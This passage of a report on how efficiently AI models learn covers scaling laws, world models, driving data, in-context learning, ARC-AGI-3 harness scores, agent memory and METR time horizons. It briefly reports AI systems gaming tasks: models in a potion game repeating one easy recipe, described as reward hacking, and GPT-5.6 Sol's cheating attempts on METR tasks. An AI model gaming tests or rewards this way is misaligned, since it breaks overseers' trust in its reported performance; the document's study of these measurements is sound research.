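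The brain is also far outside the range of the experiments. With 200 million tokens and 100 trillion synapses, it has one token for every 500,000 synapses. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per weight out of their main fit, because the losses were strangely high and the formula fitted them badly. The brain's ratio is 200,000 times lower than that threshold. The formula also describes only one kind of network that goes through its data once, so it can't rule out better networks or training methods.

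Loss is also a questionable measure of skill. One reader of Dwarkesh's essay points out that people are much worse than language models at predicting the next token, so equal loss doesn't mean equal skill. Another suggests that a small drop in loss might take a larger model past a threshold at which it suddenly learns much faster from examples. That is possible, but the formula gives no reason to expect it.

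### Practising in imagination

A chess player can try a move in her head before touching a piece. AI researchers get a similar effect with a world model, a network that learns to predict the result of each possible action. An agent can then practise on these predictions, so it needs less real experience.

Minecraft, a game in which players dig and build in a randomly generated world, is a common test. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to find a diamond. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner and colleagues, 2023) describes the first agent to find one from scratch without human examples. Every copy they trained succeeded within 100 million steps of play. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes its successor, Dreamer 4, which learned without touching the real game. It practised inside a world model trained on about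 2,500 hours of recorded human play. The agent found diamonds and clearly outperformed an earlier OpenAI agent that had used 100 times more data, though 2,500 hours is still more than a year of full-time work.

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang et al., 2024) also used the world model for planning. Its agent samples a few possible actions, tries them out in the model and gives more attention to the promising ones. It also revisits old experience as its predictions improve. After the equivalent of two hours of play per Atari game, it averaged 2.43 times the human reference score, with a median of 1.29. Scores varied widely between games. In Asterix it scored about 62,000 against a human score of 8,500, but in Private Eye it scored 100 against roughly 70,000. People still beat every deep-learning agent in the comparison on 9 of the 26 games. Most of these have rare rewards or large mazes, where it helps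 to guess the goal of the game.

Steven Byrnes, who studies AI safety and the brain, doubts that results like these explain human efficiency. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and similar games, trained on about 40 million games against itself. Byrnes says that even if later work showed it needed only 100 real games and could imagine the rest, he would still care about the 40 million, because the program had to go through them all. A person who replays a game in her head stops paying attention to what is in front of her, so in his view rehearsal uses time from the same limited lifetime as real experience. The brain might run many fast simulations unconsciously, but Byrnes finds this implausible, and nobody has measured it.

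### Thirty hours behind the wheel

A teenager can learn to drive with 20 to 30 hours of practice. At 30 miles an hour, 25 hours is 750 miles. Waymo's driverless cars have covered about 200 million miles on public roads, about 270,000 times as far. Tesla's customers have covered about 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving system, about 13 million times as far.

Prior knowledge reduces these ratios more than anything else. By 16, the teenager has been awake for roughly 80,000 hours, learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. If all those hours count as training, Tesla's ratio falls from 13 million to about 4,000 and Waymo's to about 80. Dwarkesh also counts those hours and still puts the gap at three to four orders of magnitude, which fits Tesla's mileage but not Waymo's. Mileage is also a rough measure of training data. The companies don't necessarily train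 on every mile, and they need many of the miles to check that the car is safe. They also need the car to drive far better than a teenager who has just passed a test.

Richer senses don't explain much of why a teenager can learn to drive from fewer examples than a self-driving car. Waymo's cars carry cameras and laser sensors, and a fleet collects more sensory data than any person could, although the cars have no experience of handling objects or bumping into them. Teaching doesn't obviously explain it either. The teenager has an instructor, but Tesla's many customers also correct their cars when they take over after a mistake.

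Size is a stronger candidate, because the network that drives has to fit in the car. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion weights at four bits each. The brain has over 3,000 times as many synapses. In the Chinchilla formula, extra data can't remove the penalty for a small model, so if driving follows a similar law, more miles would eventually stop helping. Byrnes replies that the car's computer wouldn't limit an experiment in a data centre. If the known methods were good enough, someone could give a large model 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and books, then 30 hours in a real car, and it would drive. He thinks no existing algorithm can do this. This approach would certainly be easier than the one self-driving car companies chose, but nobody has run the experiment at full scale.

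World models haven't removed the need for fleets. Waymo trains its system on billions of simulated miles, in a simulator based on Google's Genie 3 world model, and Tesla uses a simulator it built from its customers' video. Of the five explanations, only prior knowledge clearly accounts for a large part of the driving gap. The remaining gap is between a factor of 80 and several thousand, and part of that comes from the small computer and the higher standard.

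### Paying for data with computation

Until recently, developers had little reason to make models learn from less text, because fresh text was plentiful and using more of it was cheaper than getting models to learn more from each page. That is changing because each year the amount of text on the web grows by about 3%, while the computation used for pretraining grows about fourfold.

Kim and colleagues asked how well a model could learn from a fixed 200 million tokens with unlimited computation. That happens to be about as many as Dwarkesh estimates a person takes in by adulthood. Repeating the data and enlarging the model helped at first, but then the model began to memorise its training text, and a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. The researchers countered this with stronger weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small and discourages memorising, which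 worked best at about 30 times its usual value. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions.

When averaged, five models with 1.4 billion weights each did as well as the standard method would with 3.75 times more data. Kim and colleagues estimate that this factor would reach 5.17 with unlimited computation. Their estimate is already for infinitely large models, so multiplying it by the data saving from the Chinchilla formula would count the same gain twice. They also kept most of the benefit in one small model by training it partly on text that a group of models had generated.

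They found a larger saving in mathematics. Starting from an existing model with 3 billion weights, they trained eight copies on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, with several passes over it. Together, the copies averaged 40.6% on three maths tests, while one model trained in the ordinary way on all 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. The researchers put the data saving at 17.5 times, though part of it came from adjusting training settings that were left unchanged in the ordinary run.

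Another approach is to rewrite the data. In synthetic bootstrapped pretraining (Yang and colleagues, 2025), a program finds pairs of documents on related subjects. A model learns to write one document in each pair from the other, then produces new documents to add to the original text. To do this, the model has to work out what the two documents have in common, which ordinary pretraining doesn't directly train it to do. In tests with models of 3 and 6 billion weights and up to a trillion training tokens, this method achieved up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that would come from 20 times more distinct text.

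Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models on cellular automata before showing them any language. Cellular automata are grids of cells that change at each step according to their neighbours. Each grid followed a different random rule, so the model had to work out the rule from earlier steps to predict the next one. After about 160 million tokens of this, the researchers moved on to ordinary text, mathematics or code. The models learned 1.4 to 1.6 times faster and ended with up to 6% lower perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. Starting with the grids helped more than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of web text. Developers can therefore give a model a useful prior without any real data, perhaps as evolution does for a baby, though the gain was modest.

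### Is a better algorithm missing?

Dwarkesh thinks the gap is real and that scaling current models cannot close it. In his view, AI has improved mainly because companies keep adding better data, and he isn't sure that models have become much more sample-efficient in recent years. He points out that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Competitors can copy data, but not training tricks, by collecting a model's answers, so he infers that data drives progress. His best argument is that a lack of prior knowledge can't explain the gap, because pretrained models already have broad knowledge and still seem to need hundreds of experts for each new skill. An experienced programmer doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language.

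The case against him is that most of the famous comparisons are unfair. They compare an educated adult with a network that starts from random weights, or a brain with a small model built to be cheap. DeepMind's AlphaStar, for example, played the equivalent of about 13,300 years of the strategy game StarCraft II against itself, but it had to learn from scratch much of what a new human player already knows. On this view, the gap that remains in a fair comparison comes from a few known omissions, such as world models, better use of old experience and learning that continues after release. Developers could add these, mostly by using more computation. There is some evidence that prior knowledge can close most of the gap. When researchers gave a program hand-written knowledge of objects, physics, agents and goals, it learned Atari-style games almost as efficiently as people do. But the researchers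 had to write that knowledge in, and no one has yet shown that deep learning can acquire the equivalent by itself.

Byrnes agrees that 30 hours of driving practice and a fleet's mileage aren't comparable. He still thinks the brain uses a much better learning algorithm that nobody has found, and he points to its ability to keep learning throughout life and to the way its circuits differ from a language model's layers. He guesses that a machine could reach human-level intelligence with about one gaming graphics card, even for training. He bases this mostly on estimates of how much computation the brain does, and only in small part on the sample-efficiency gap. His critics think training would take at least a thousand times more computing power. The difference matters for policy because governments can track large data centres but not everyone who owns a gaming computer.

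The measured gains from better training range from a few-fold to 17-fold, and it isn't clear whether they multiply when combined. They are too small to show that the gap isn't real, but the driving example shows that counting fairly can reduce a ratio in the millions to one in the thousands or less. Dwarkesh is probably right that larger versions of today's models won't be enough, but that doesn't mean the missing part is a single discovery of the kind Byrnes expects.

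### Does it matter if training happens only once?

A very inefficient way of learning can still be profitable if enough people use the result. If teaching a model a skill costs $10 million and customers use that skill a billion times, the teaching adds one cent to the cost of each use. Dwarkesh points out that nobody would employ a person who had to read every public code repository before writing a program, but a model that does so can then work for millions of customers at once. He expects companies to automate common tasks this way, but he also thinks many jobs involve daily problems that nobody could have trained for. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is now.

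Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that greater sample efficiency wouldn't help with most tasks, because the data doesn't exist. Programmers leave their work as text in public archives such as GitHub, but no such archive records how people closed investment deals. A model can read any amount of advice about negotiating and still have no record of how a negotiator handled a real deal. Learning a thousand times more from each example doesn't help a model that has no relevant examples. Reed concludes that AI companies will have to deploy their models throughout the economy to get the data.

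That makes sample efficiency more important once the model is at work. A person who starts a new job has no archive of it either, but improves by doing it. A firm might close three investment deals in a decade, so only a learner that needs very few examples could improve from them.

The same reasoning applies to the candle shop. Every shop in the country can share the cost of teaching an agent about sales tax. But only this shop's owner needs the agent to learn that the shop's courier breaks glass jars, and if that takes a thousand broken jars, a person will do the job more cheaply.

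## How fast does a trained model learn a new task, and does the learning last?

The agent in the candle shop should be able to learn from a few broken jars, because a trained language model can pick up a rule from a few examples in its input. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar puzzle games in fewer moves than the typical person who solved them. Keeping what it learns is harder for the agent, because it has to save each lesson as text and loses anything it leaves out.

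### Why a few examples can be enough

Every document in a model's pretraining data has its own subject, author and format. A model that infers these from the first few lines predicts the rest better, so training pushes it to do this. If the input is "cheese: fromage, bread: pain, milk:", a trained model continues with "lait". It learned French during pretraining, and the two examples only show that the task is translation.

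Suppose a model can already do a thousand different things with a word, and each is equally likely to be the one we want. Picking out the right one takes $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits of information, which a couple of examples can easily supply. An untrained network would first have to learn the skill itself, such as French. A language model can sometimes learn a new small game in a few hundred actions because it starts with a much better prior than the game-playing agent in the previous section, which needed 4 million.

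It also means that in-context learning should be weakest where the prior is poor or the examples leave many possibilities open. Experiments that give people and models the same few examples can test this.

### Guessing a rule from one number

Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, used the number game, in which the player sees one to four numbers from a hidden category and judges which other numbers up to 100 belong to it. People who saw a single number, such as 10, gave some weight to nearby numbers and some to numbers that fit the same rule, such as multiples of five. OpenAI's o1-mini mostly accepted only the number it had seen, and started to generalise when it saw two.

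The researchers compared both with a Bayesian model, which considers every category $h$ that contains all the examples and weighs it by

$$P(h \mid X) \propto P(h)\left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^{n}$$

Here $P(h)$ is how plausible the category was beforehand, $|h|$ is how many numbers it contains and $n$ is the number of examples. Small categories gain support quickly as examples accumulate. There are 50 even numbers up to 100 but only six powers of two from 2 to 64. After the examples 2 and 8, the powers of two are therefore $(50/6)^2$, or about 69, times as well supported as the even numbers, before accounting for $P(h)$. The Bayesian model then averages over all the categories instead of choosing one.

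People's answers were fairly close to this model. On a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means completely different, their average distance from it was 0.36, and o1-mini's was 0.56. With four examples, people and o1-mini were about equally close to it. The version of the model that fitted o1-mini best, at 0.42, ignored prior plausibility and chose the category that made the examples most likely. That explains o1-mini's failure with one example, because the smallest category containing 10 is 10 alone, and a player who looks only at likelihood has no reason to include any other number.

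The number game has no right answer, however, so accepting only 10 is cautious rather than wrong. The human figures also average the answers of at least nine people. Even if each person had used just one rule, different from everyone else's, the average would look as if people weigh many rules at once. o1-mini is also an old model, and it was given minimal instructions that encouraged a direct yes or no. The three other models that Bazigaran and Sohn tried, also old now, generalised less well than o1-mini.

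### Choosing what to learn

A shop manager has to decide what to find out, as well as learn from the results. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) had 175 people and five language models play a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, the player chose one of six potions and guessed which two or four ingredients to add, and in what order. The game then showed whether the guess was right. Some recipes contained others, so solving an easy potion could help with a harder one. The game ended with a surprise test on all six potions, plus two new ones whose recipes a player could infer from the others.

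During the learning phase, people guessed right 40% of the time, and GPT-5, Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better. But in the test on the six familiar potions, people rose to 64%, while GPT-5 and Qwen3 fell significantly. Those two models had found an easy recipe and kept repeating it, so they succeeded often but learned nothing about the other potions. Gemini explored more widely and scored almost perfectly in the test. On the two new potions, people averaged only 15%, and Gemini came close to that.

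The model's input contained every earlier turn, including any recipe it had found, so forgetting doesn't explain the fall. Molinaro and colleagues describe the repetition as a kind of reward hacking, meaning that the models collected successes without doing what the game was for. That is a little harsh, since nobody had told the models to learn every recipe, but the people learned them all without being told or paid to.

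GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning in the main experiment. When the researchers had the models reason step by step, the drop shrank but GPT-5's choice of potions hardly changed. They also had a newer model, GPT-5.4, play the on-screen version of the game that people had played, and reached the same overall conclusion. Gemini's results suggest that only some language models have this weakness. It is still a practical problem for an owner who leaves an agent in charge, because an agent that finds one profitable candle may never try the greeting cards.

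### Games without instructions

The best-known test of how efficiently a model learns something new is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games released in March 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation, which made the games, describes them in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, which object the player controls or how to win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Easy early levels teach the basics, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, and nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't matter.

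The foundation paid members of the public in San Francisco to try the games. Usually about ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished on their first attempt. For each level, it ranked the people who completed the level by how many actions they used and took the middle person's count as the human baseline. With an even number of people, it used the higher of the two middle counts.

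An AI system's score depends on how its actions compare with that baseline. If the baseline for level $\ell$ is $h_\ell$ actions and the system used $a_\ell$, the score for the level is

$$S_\ell = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_\ell}{a_\ell}\right)^2\right)$$

This is the official scorer's version, as *VISTA* (2026), a paper on giving models visual access to such games, sets it out. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, so in a game with $n$ levels of which the system finishes the first $k$, the game score is

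$$S = \min\left(\frac{1+2+\dots+k}{1+2+\dots+n},\ \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} \ell\, S_\ell}{1+2+\dots+n}\right)$$

The first term stops a system from making up for unfinished levels by being very efficient on easy ones. In an example from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, a system that finishes four of five levels can earn at most 10/15, or 66.7%. The total score is the average over all the games. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

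Squaring penalizes extra actions heavily. A system that finished every level with 50% more actions than the baseline would score 44%, and one that needed five times as many would score 4%. A score of 1% therefore doesn't mean a model can do 1% of what a person can. A level reaches its maximum score when a system uses about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, so a slightly better player and a much better one can get the same score.

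momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, compares the whole scheme to "p-hacking", in which researchers adjust an analysis until it gives the result they want. The foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two people finished each one. The baseline also leaves out everyone who gave up on a level. The criticism has some force. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, and people finished the game in only 145 of them, or 42%. From the same records, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48%.

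The models of March 2026 scored so far below even 48% that the gap would be obvious with any choice of baseline. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% under the revised scoring rules, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%.

### Two scores for one model

By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%. In September, Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, or scaffolding, around the model. The harness matters here because it determines what stays in the model's input between moves.

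The official Standard harness works the same way for every company's models. It carries the model's visible replies forward to the next turn, so the model can leave itself notes, but it discards the model's private reasoning after every move. OpenAI says it also drops the oldest messages once the text exceeds 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, only about 40 screens fit. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it keeps the private reasoning between moves and uses compaction, which replaces older material with a summary when the text gets too long.

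ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on 55 semi-private games, which the public can't play, at six settings for how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

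More reasoning makes little difference when the model has good memory but helps a great deal when it doesn't, presumably because the model must then work out the game again on every move. Oddly, Astra did twice as well with no private reasoning as with a little, possibly because it then wrote its thoughts in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. Better memory was also cheaper. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, while the best Standard run cost $26,098.

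OpenAI had made the same point in July about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction. Its official score on the semi-private games was 7.8%. ARC Prize replied that it leaves out each company's special settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize has since decided to publish both kinds of score.

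TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, the score rose from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%, which is still an enormous improvement.

The Provider Adapter score is the fairer comparison with people, because a person playing a game remembers what she was thinking on earlier moves. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. At the time of release, ARC Prize expected models to need far more exploration than people even when they succeeded. It now reports that once a frontier model has worked out how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

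The Standard score is more informative about long jobs, where the full record won't fit and an agent depends on its own notes. The score of 62.7% is well short of perfect. Testers averaged about 48% on the public games, and the semi-private games are harder, so 62.7% is probably above what the average person would score. Astra kept its notes compact by inventing a shorthand for each game, in which an entry such as "retract10 to2" stood for a change to one of the moving parts.

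These results don't show that Astra learns as cheaply as a person, since it has no limit on its thinking time between moves. The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempt, before bonuses. Astra had also been trained on far more text before its first move than any player in San Francisco had read. ARC Prize also stresses that the games are predictable, with fixed rules and a clear end, and that it isn't claiming Astra has general intelligence.

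Developers may also have prepared their models for puzzles of this kind. The foundation suspects they did so for the two earlier ARC tests, because Gemini 3 used the tests' colour code in its reasoning when the prompt hadn't mentioned it. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation made the private games different from the public ones. This makes memorised solutions useless, but a model could still benefit from general practice at working out strange games, as a person who has played many video games would.

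### How much can a harness teach?

Outsiders have since reported near-perfect scores with weaker models. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Claude Opus 5 and compares it with the official 30.16%. The ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an entry called Tycho at 100% for $2,986. This score is also self-reported and comes from the public games. Strands Agents presumably used the public games too, since outsiders can't play the private ones, so its score isn't directly comparable with the official one.

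High scores on the public games are weak evidence about learning, because the people who build a harness can study the games first. ARC-AGI-3 describes a test of this, in which hired researchers built harnesses using three of the public games and the harnesses were then tried on the others. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it.

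The Duke researchers conclude from the successes that models aren't limited by their ability to see the screen. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues instead that perception, rather than planning, governs performance on these games. The Duke result can't settle this, because the harness let the model examine the grid with its own programs, which may have helped it to see.

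Some of the better harnesses make a model use its experience more carefully. One on the community leaderboard, Retrodict, records every screen and makes the model check any proposed rule against that record before making another move. This saves actions because the model doesn't have to test a rule in the game if an earlier screen already rules it out. In a more advanced set-up, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. For the maze game, Astra wrote a program to plan routes, then added others for combat and for predicting the patrols, and checked its predictions against what it saw. The programs served partly as memory, since Astra no longer had to work out the same thing twice.

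### When the learning leaves the window

Everything Astra learned about the maze was in its input or its files, so a fresh copy without notes would know nothing about the maze. Likewise, once a shop agent's conversation outgrows the context window, or the owner starts a new conversation, the agent keeps only what it wrote down about the courier.

A bigger window postpones the problem. At the 2,000 words an hour that Dwarkesh assumes for a growing person, a 40-hour week comes to 80,000 words, or about 107,000 tokens. A million-token window would then hold just over nine weeks of work, or less if the job involved pictures or long files.

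A full window also makes a model somewhat worse at using what is in it. A model decides how much each earlier token should influence the next one by giving every token a score and converting the scores into shares that add up to one, a mechanism called attention. Suppose one token is relevant, with a score of $s$, and $n$ others are irrelevant, with scores of 0. The relevant token's share is

$$w = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + n}$$

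With $s = 8$, the share is 75% among 1,000 irrelevant tokens but only 3% among 100,000. Real models do much better than this simplified calculation suggests, because they run many such comparisons in parallel and can learn to give relevant tokens much higher scores. OpenAI says only that a fuller window "can slightly impair performance". But the calculation shows why adding text always has some downside, and why a short summary can work better than the full record.

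*On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) calculates how much information a summary loses when a patient reports pain on a ten-point scale. True severity varies continuously from 0 to 1, so each report covers a range of width 0.1. The best guess is the middle of that range, which leaves an average squared error of $0.1^2/12$. More patients, more training or a larger model can't reduce that error, because the model never receives the missing information. The paper also proves more generally that if the possible tasks differ in more ways than a prompt can express, the model will confuse some of them.

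An agent's notes to itself work in the same way. "The courier sometimes breaks jars" could describe one breakage in fifty or one in five, and only the second is a reason to change courier. The error in the pain example is only about 3% of the scale, though, and a limit that can't be removed may still be too small to matter. Mguni and colleagues themselves suggest that external memory could help by giving the model more of the relevant information.

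Wrong notes are a more common danger. An agent may write down a guess and later read it as a fact. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an agent that gives each entry a confidence level, from 1 for an untested guess to 5 for something it has confirmed repeatedly. A separate process revises the entries at regular intervals, and also whenever the agent loses or finishes a level. Other harnesses reduce how much needs to be written down. In one by the company Symbolica, a coordinating model leaves all the playing to other models and receives only short summaries from them, so its context window fills slowly.

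How much a note helps also depends on the model that reads it. Agno's *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* reports that a small Gemini model scored 37.33 on the public games by itself and 96.42 with notes written by GPT-5.6. Agno, which sells software for agents, presents this as a way for cheap models to use what an expensive one has learned. But its results page, *ARC-AGI Arcade*, shows that DeepSeek V4 Flash reached only 50.10 with notes from GPT-5.6. The notes came from the same games that the models then played, so this was closer to reading a walkthrough than to applying experience to something new. Much of a shop manager's work is repetitive, though, so notes on the same tasks would often be enough.

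### Writing the lesson into the weights

The obvious alternative is to keep training the model while it works, at the risk of catastrophic forgetting. To see where that risk comes from, let $L_{\text{old}}$ be the model's loss on its existing skills and $L_{\text{new}}$ its loss on the new lesson. Training on the lesson moves the weights a small step, of size $\eta$, in the direction that reduces $L_{\text{new}}$ fastest. The loss on the old skills then changes by approximately

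$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_{\text{old}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{new}} + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, \nabla L_{\text{new}}^{\top} H\, \nabla L_{\text{new}}$$

The symbol $\nabla$ stands for the direction in which a loss rises fastest, and $H$ measures how sharply the old loss curves around the current weights. The first term can help or harm the old skills, depending on whether the old and new skills call for similar changes to the weights. But if the model has already learned the old skills as well as it can, that term is about zero, and the second term can't be negative, so learning something new either leaves the old skills unchanged or makes them worse. The damage adds up over thousands of training steps when there is no old material to correct the drift.

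Developers can mix old examples into the new training, but they then have to store and reprocess them for every lesson. They can also add a penalty for changing weights that matter to old skills:

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

Here $F_i$ estimates how important weight $i$ is to the model's existing skills. Raising $\lambda$ reduces forgetting but makes new tasks harder to learn, and when $\lambda$ is large the model can hardly learn them.

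Test-time training avoids the conflict by making the change temporary. Just before answering, the system trains briefly on the task's examples, and it can discard the new weights afterwards. This worked well on the earlier ARC tests, where each task is a few pairs of grids that follow a hidden rule. *ARC-AGI-3* calls it the breakthrough of the 2024 competition, where it reached 53.5% on the first test's private tasks. In 2025 a team from NVIDIA won with 24% on the harder second test, using a model with only 4 billion weights and a large supply of synthetic puzzles. The method shows that a small change to the weights can teach a model a rule from very few examples. It provides little evidence about whether a model can keep the rule, because resetting the system after each task also removes any side effects of the training.

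Self-distillation tries to make a lesson permanent with less damage. A model that has a note in its input can already answer correctly, so it can act as a teacher for a copy of itself that hasn't got the note. In the notation from earlier in the report, where $f$ is the fact and $x$ a question, the developer trains new weights $\theta_1$ to reduce

$$\mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid f \oplus x)\ \|\ \pi_{\theta_1}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

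which measures how far the copy's answers differ from the teacher's. The copy starts out identical to the teacher, so on questions that have nothing to do with the fact, the two already nearly agree. Including such questions in the training therefore holds the old behaviour in place. The copy can't learn anything the teacher got wrong, however, so this method transfers what the model learned in context, including its mistakes.

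Nested Learning, which Google researchers proposed in 2025, instead changes the model's design so that different parts of the network update at different speeds. The fast parts can absorb recent events while the slow parts keep long-standing knowledge. This is attractive because it removes the sharp division between a context window that lasts for one conversation and weights that last until the next release.

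Even with a perfect method, changed weights would need new safety checks, which is a commercial problem. Only one of a model's millions of customers needs to know about this courier, and giving each customer separate weights would mean checking every set. A note in a file is also easier to read, correct and delete than a change to the weights.

### Are notes enough?

Byrnes counts lifelong learning among the brain's advantages. Another participant in the same discussion expects larger models to reach general intelligence without it, but calls the result "hobbled" because it would still be slow to acquire deep skills. On this view, a model that relies on notes instead of learning is like someone who relies on a phrasebook instead of learning the language, and who doesn't get faster with practice because they have to look up every sentence.

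The opposing view has much better evidence than it did a year ago. When its reasoning was kept and its history compressed, Astra went from knowing nothing about a game to finishing it more efficiently than most people who finished it, without any change to its weights. Notes can also store skills as well as facts. The agent could rerun the programs it wrote for the maze without having to work anything out again. If models keep getting better at deciding what to record, they may be able to store much of what people learn on the job as notes and code.

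ARC-AGI-3 can't show which of these views is right, because each player plays a game only once, and people usually finish within 20 minutes. The potion game was also short. A better test would give a person and an agent the same job for several months, let both keep notes, and count the mistakes each made in the first week and in the twentieth. One line in a file should be enough to record the lessons about the courier and the jars, so the test would need tasks in which the useful knowledge is hard to put into words, such as telling which customers are about to leave.

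## How long a task can a model carry through?

By late 2026, the best language models reportedly had about a 50% chance of finishing a well-defined software task that takes a skilled person a working week. In real research work at OpenAI, they had the same chance on tasks of roughly two to four hours. For an 80% success rate, the tasks have to be much shorter. A job that lasts months, like running the candle shop, has thousands of steps, so a lot depends on what happens to small mistakes along the way.

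### Small mistakes over many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, every step matters and it never repairs a mistake. The chance that $n$ steps in a row all succeed is $p^n$. At 99% a step, 100 steps all succeed 37% of the time. At 99.9%, they do so 90% of the time. The number of steps the agent can take before the chance of a clean run falls to one half is

$$n_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p} \approx \frac{0.69}{1-p}$$

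which is 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that this makes progress easy to miss. A rise from 99% to 99.9% barely shows on a test of single steps, but it makes the agent's longest reliable run ten times longer.

The formula underestimates the chance of success when an agent can notice and repair its mistakes. If it catches nine out of ten in time, only 0.1% of its steps do lasting damage, and the chance of getting through 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Agents that write software benefit a great deal from this, because a program that won't run produces an error message. The shop agent benefits less, because no error message appears when it refunds the wrong customer, and the money is hard to get back.

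The formula can also be too optimistic, because one mistake may make the next more likely. It also treats every failure as random, when the model may lack a skill that the task needs.

### Timing tasks on people

Nobody can count the steps in most real tasks, so METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures a task by how long a skilled person takes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score automatically. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses estimates.

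An agent then attempts each task six times. After checking the attempts for cheating, METR fits a curve to the results, which has the form

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person takes to do a task, $P(t)$ is the agent's chance of completing it, and $b$ sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon.

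The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can run. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

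| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | not reliable |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
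| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | over 270 hours | not reliable |

The figures for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 come from a table that METR (2026) published in January. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In the January data, horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the whole period since 2019.

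### Why the numbers break down above 16 hours

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. Its January suite had 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Once a model solves most of the long tasks, the estimate depends on a handful of failures. METR therefore labels measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was already 5 to 66 hours, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein describing that measurement as "extremely noisy."

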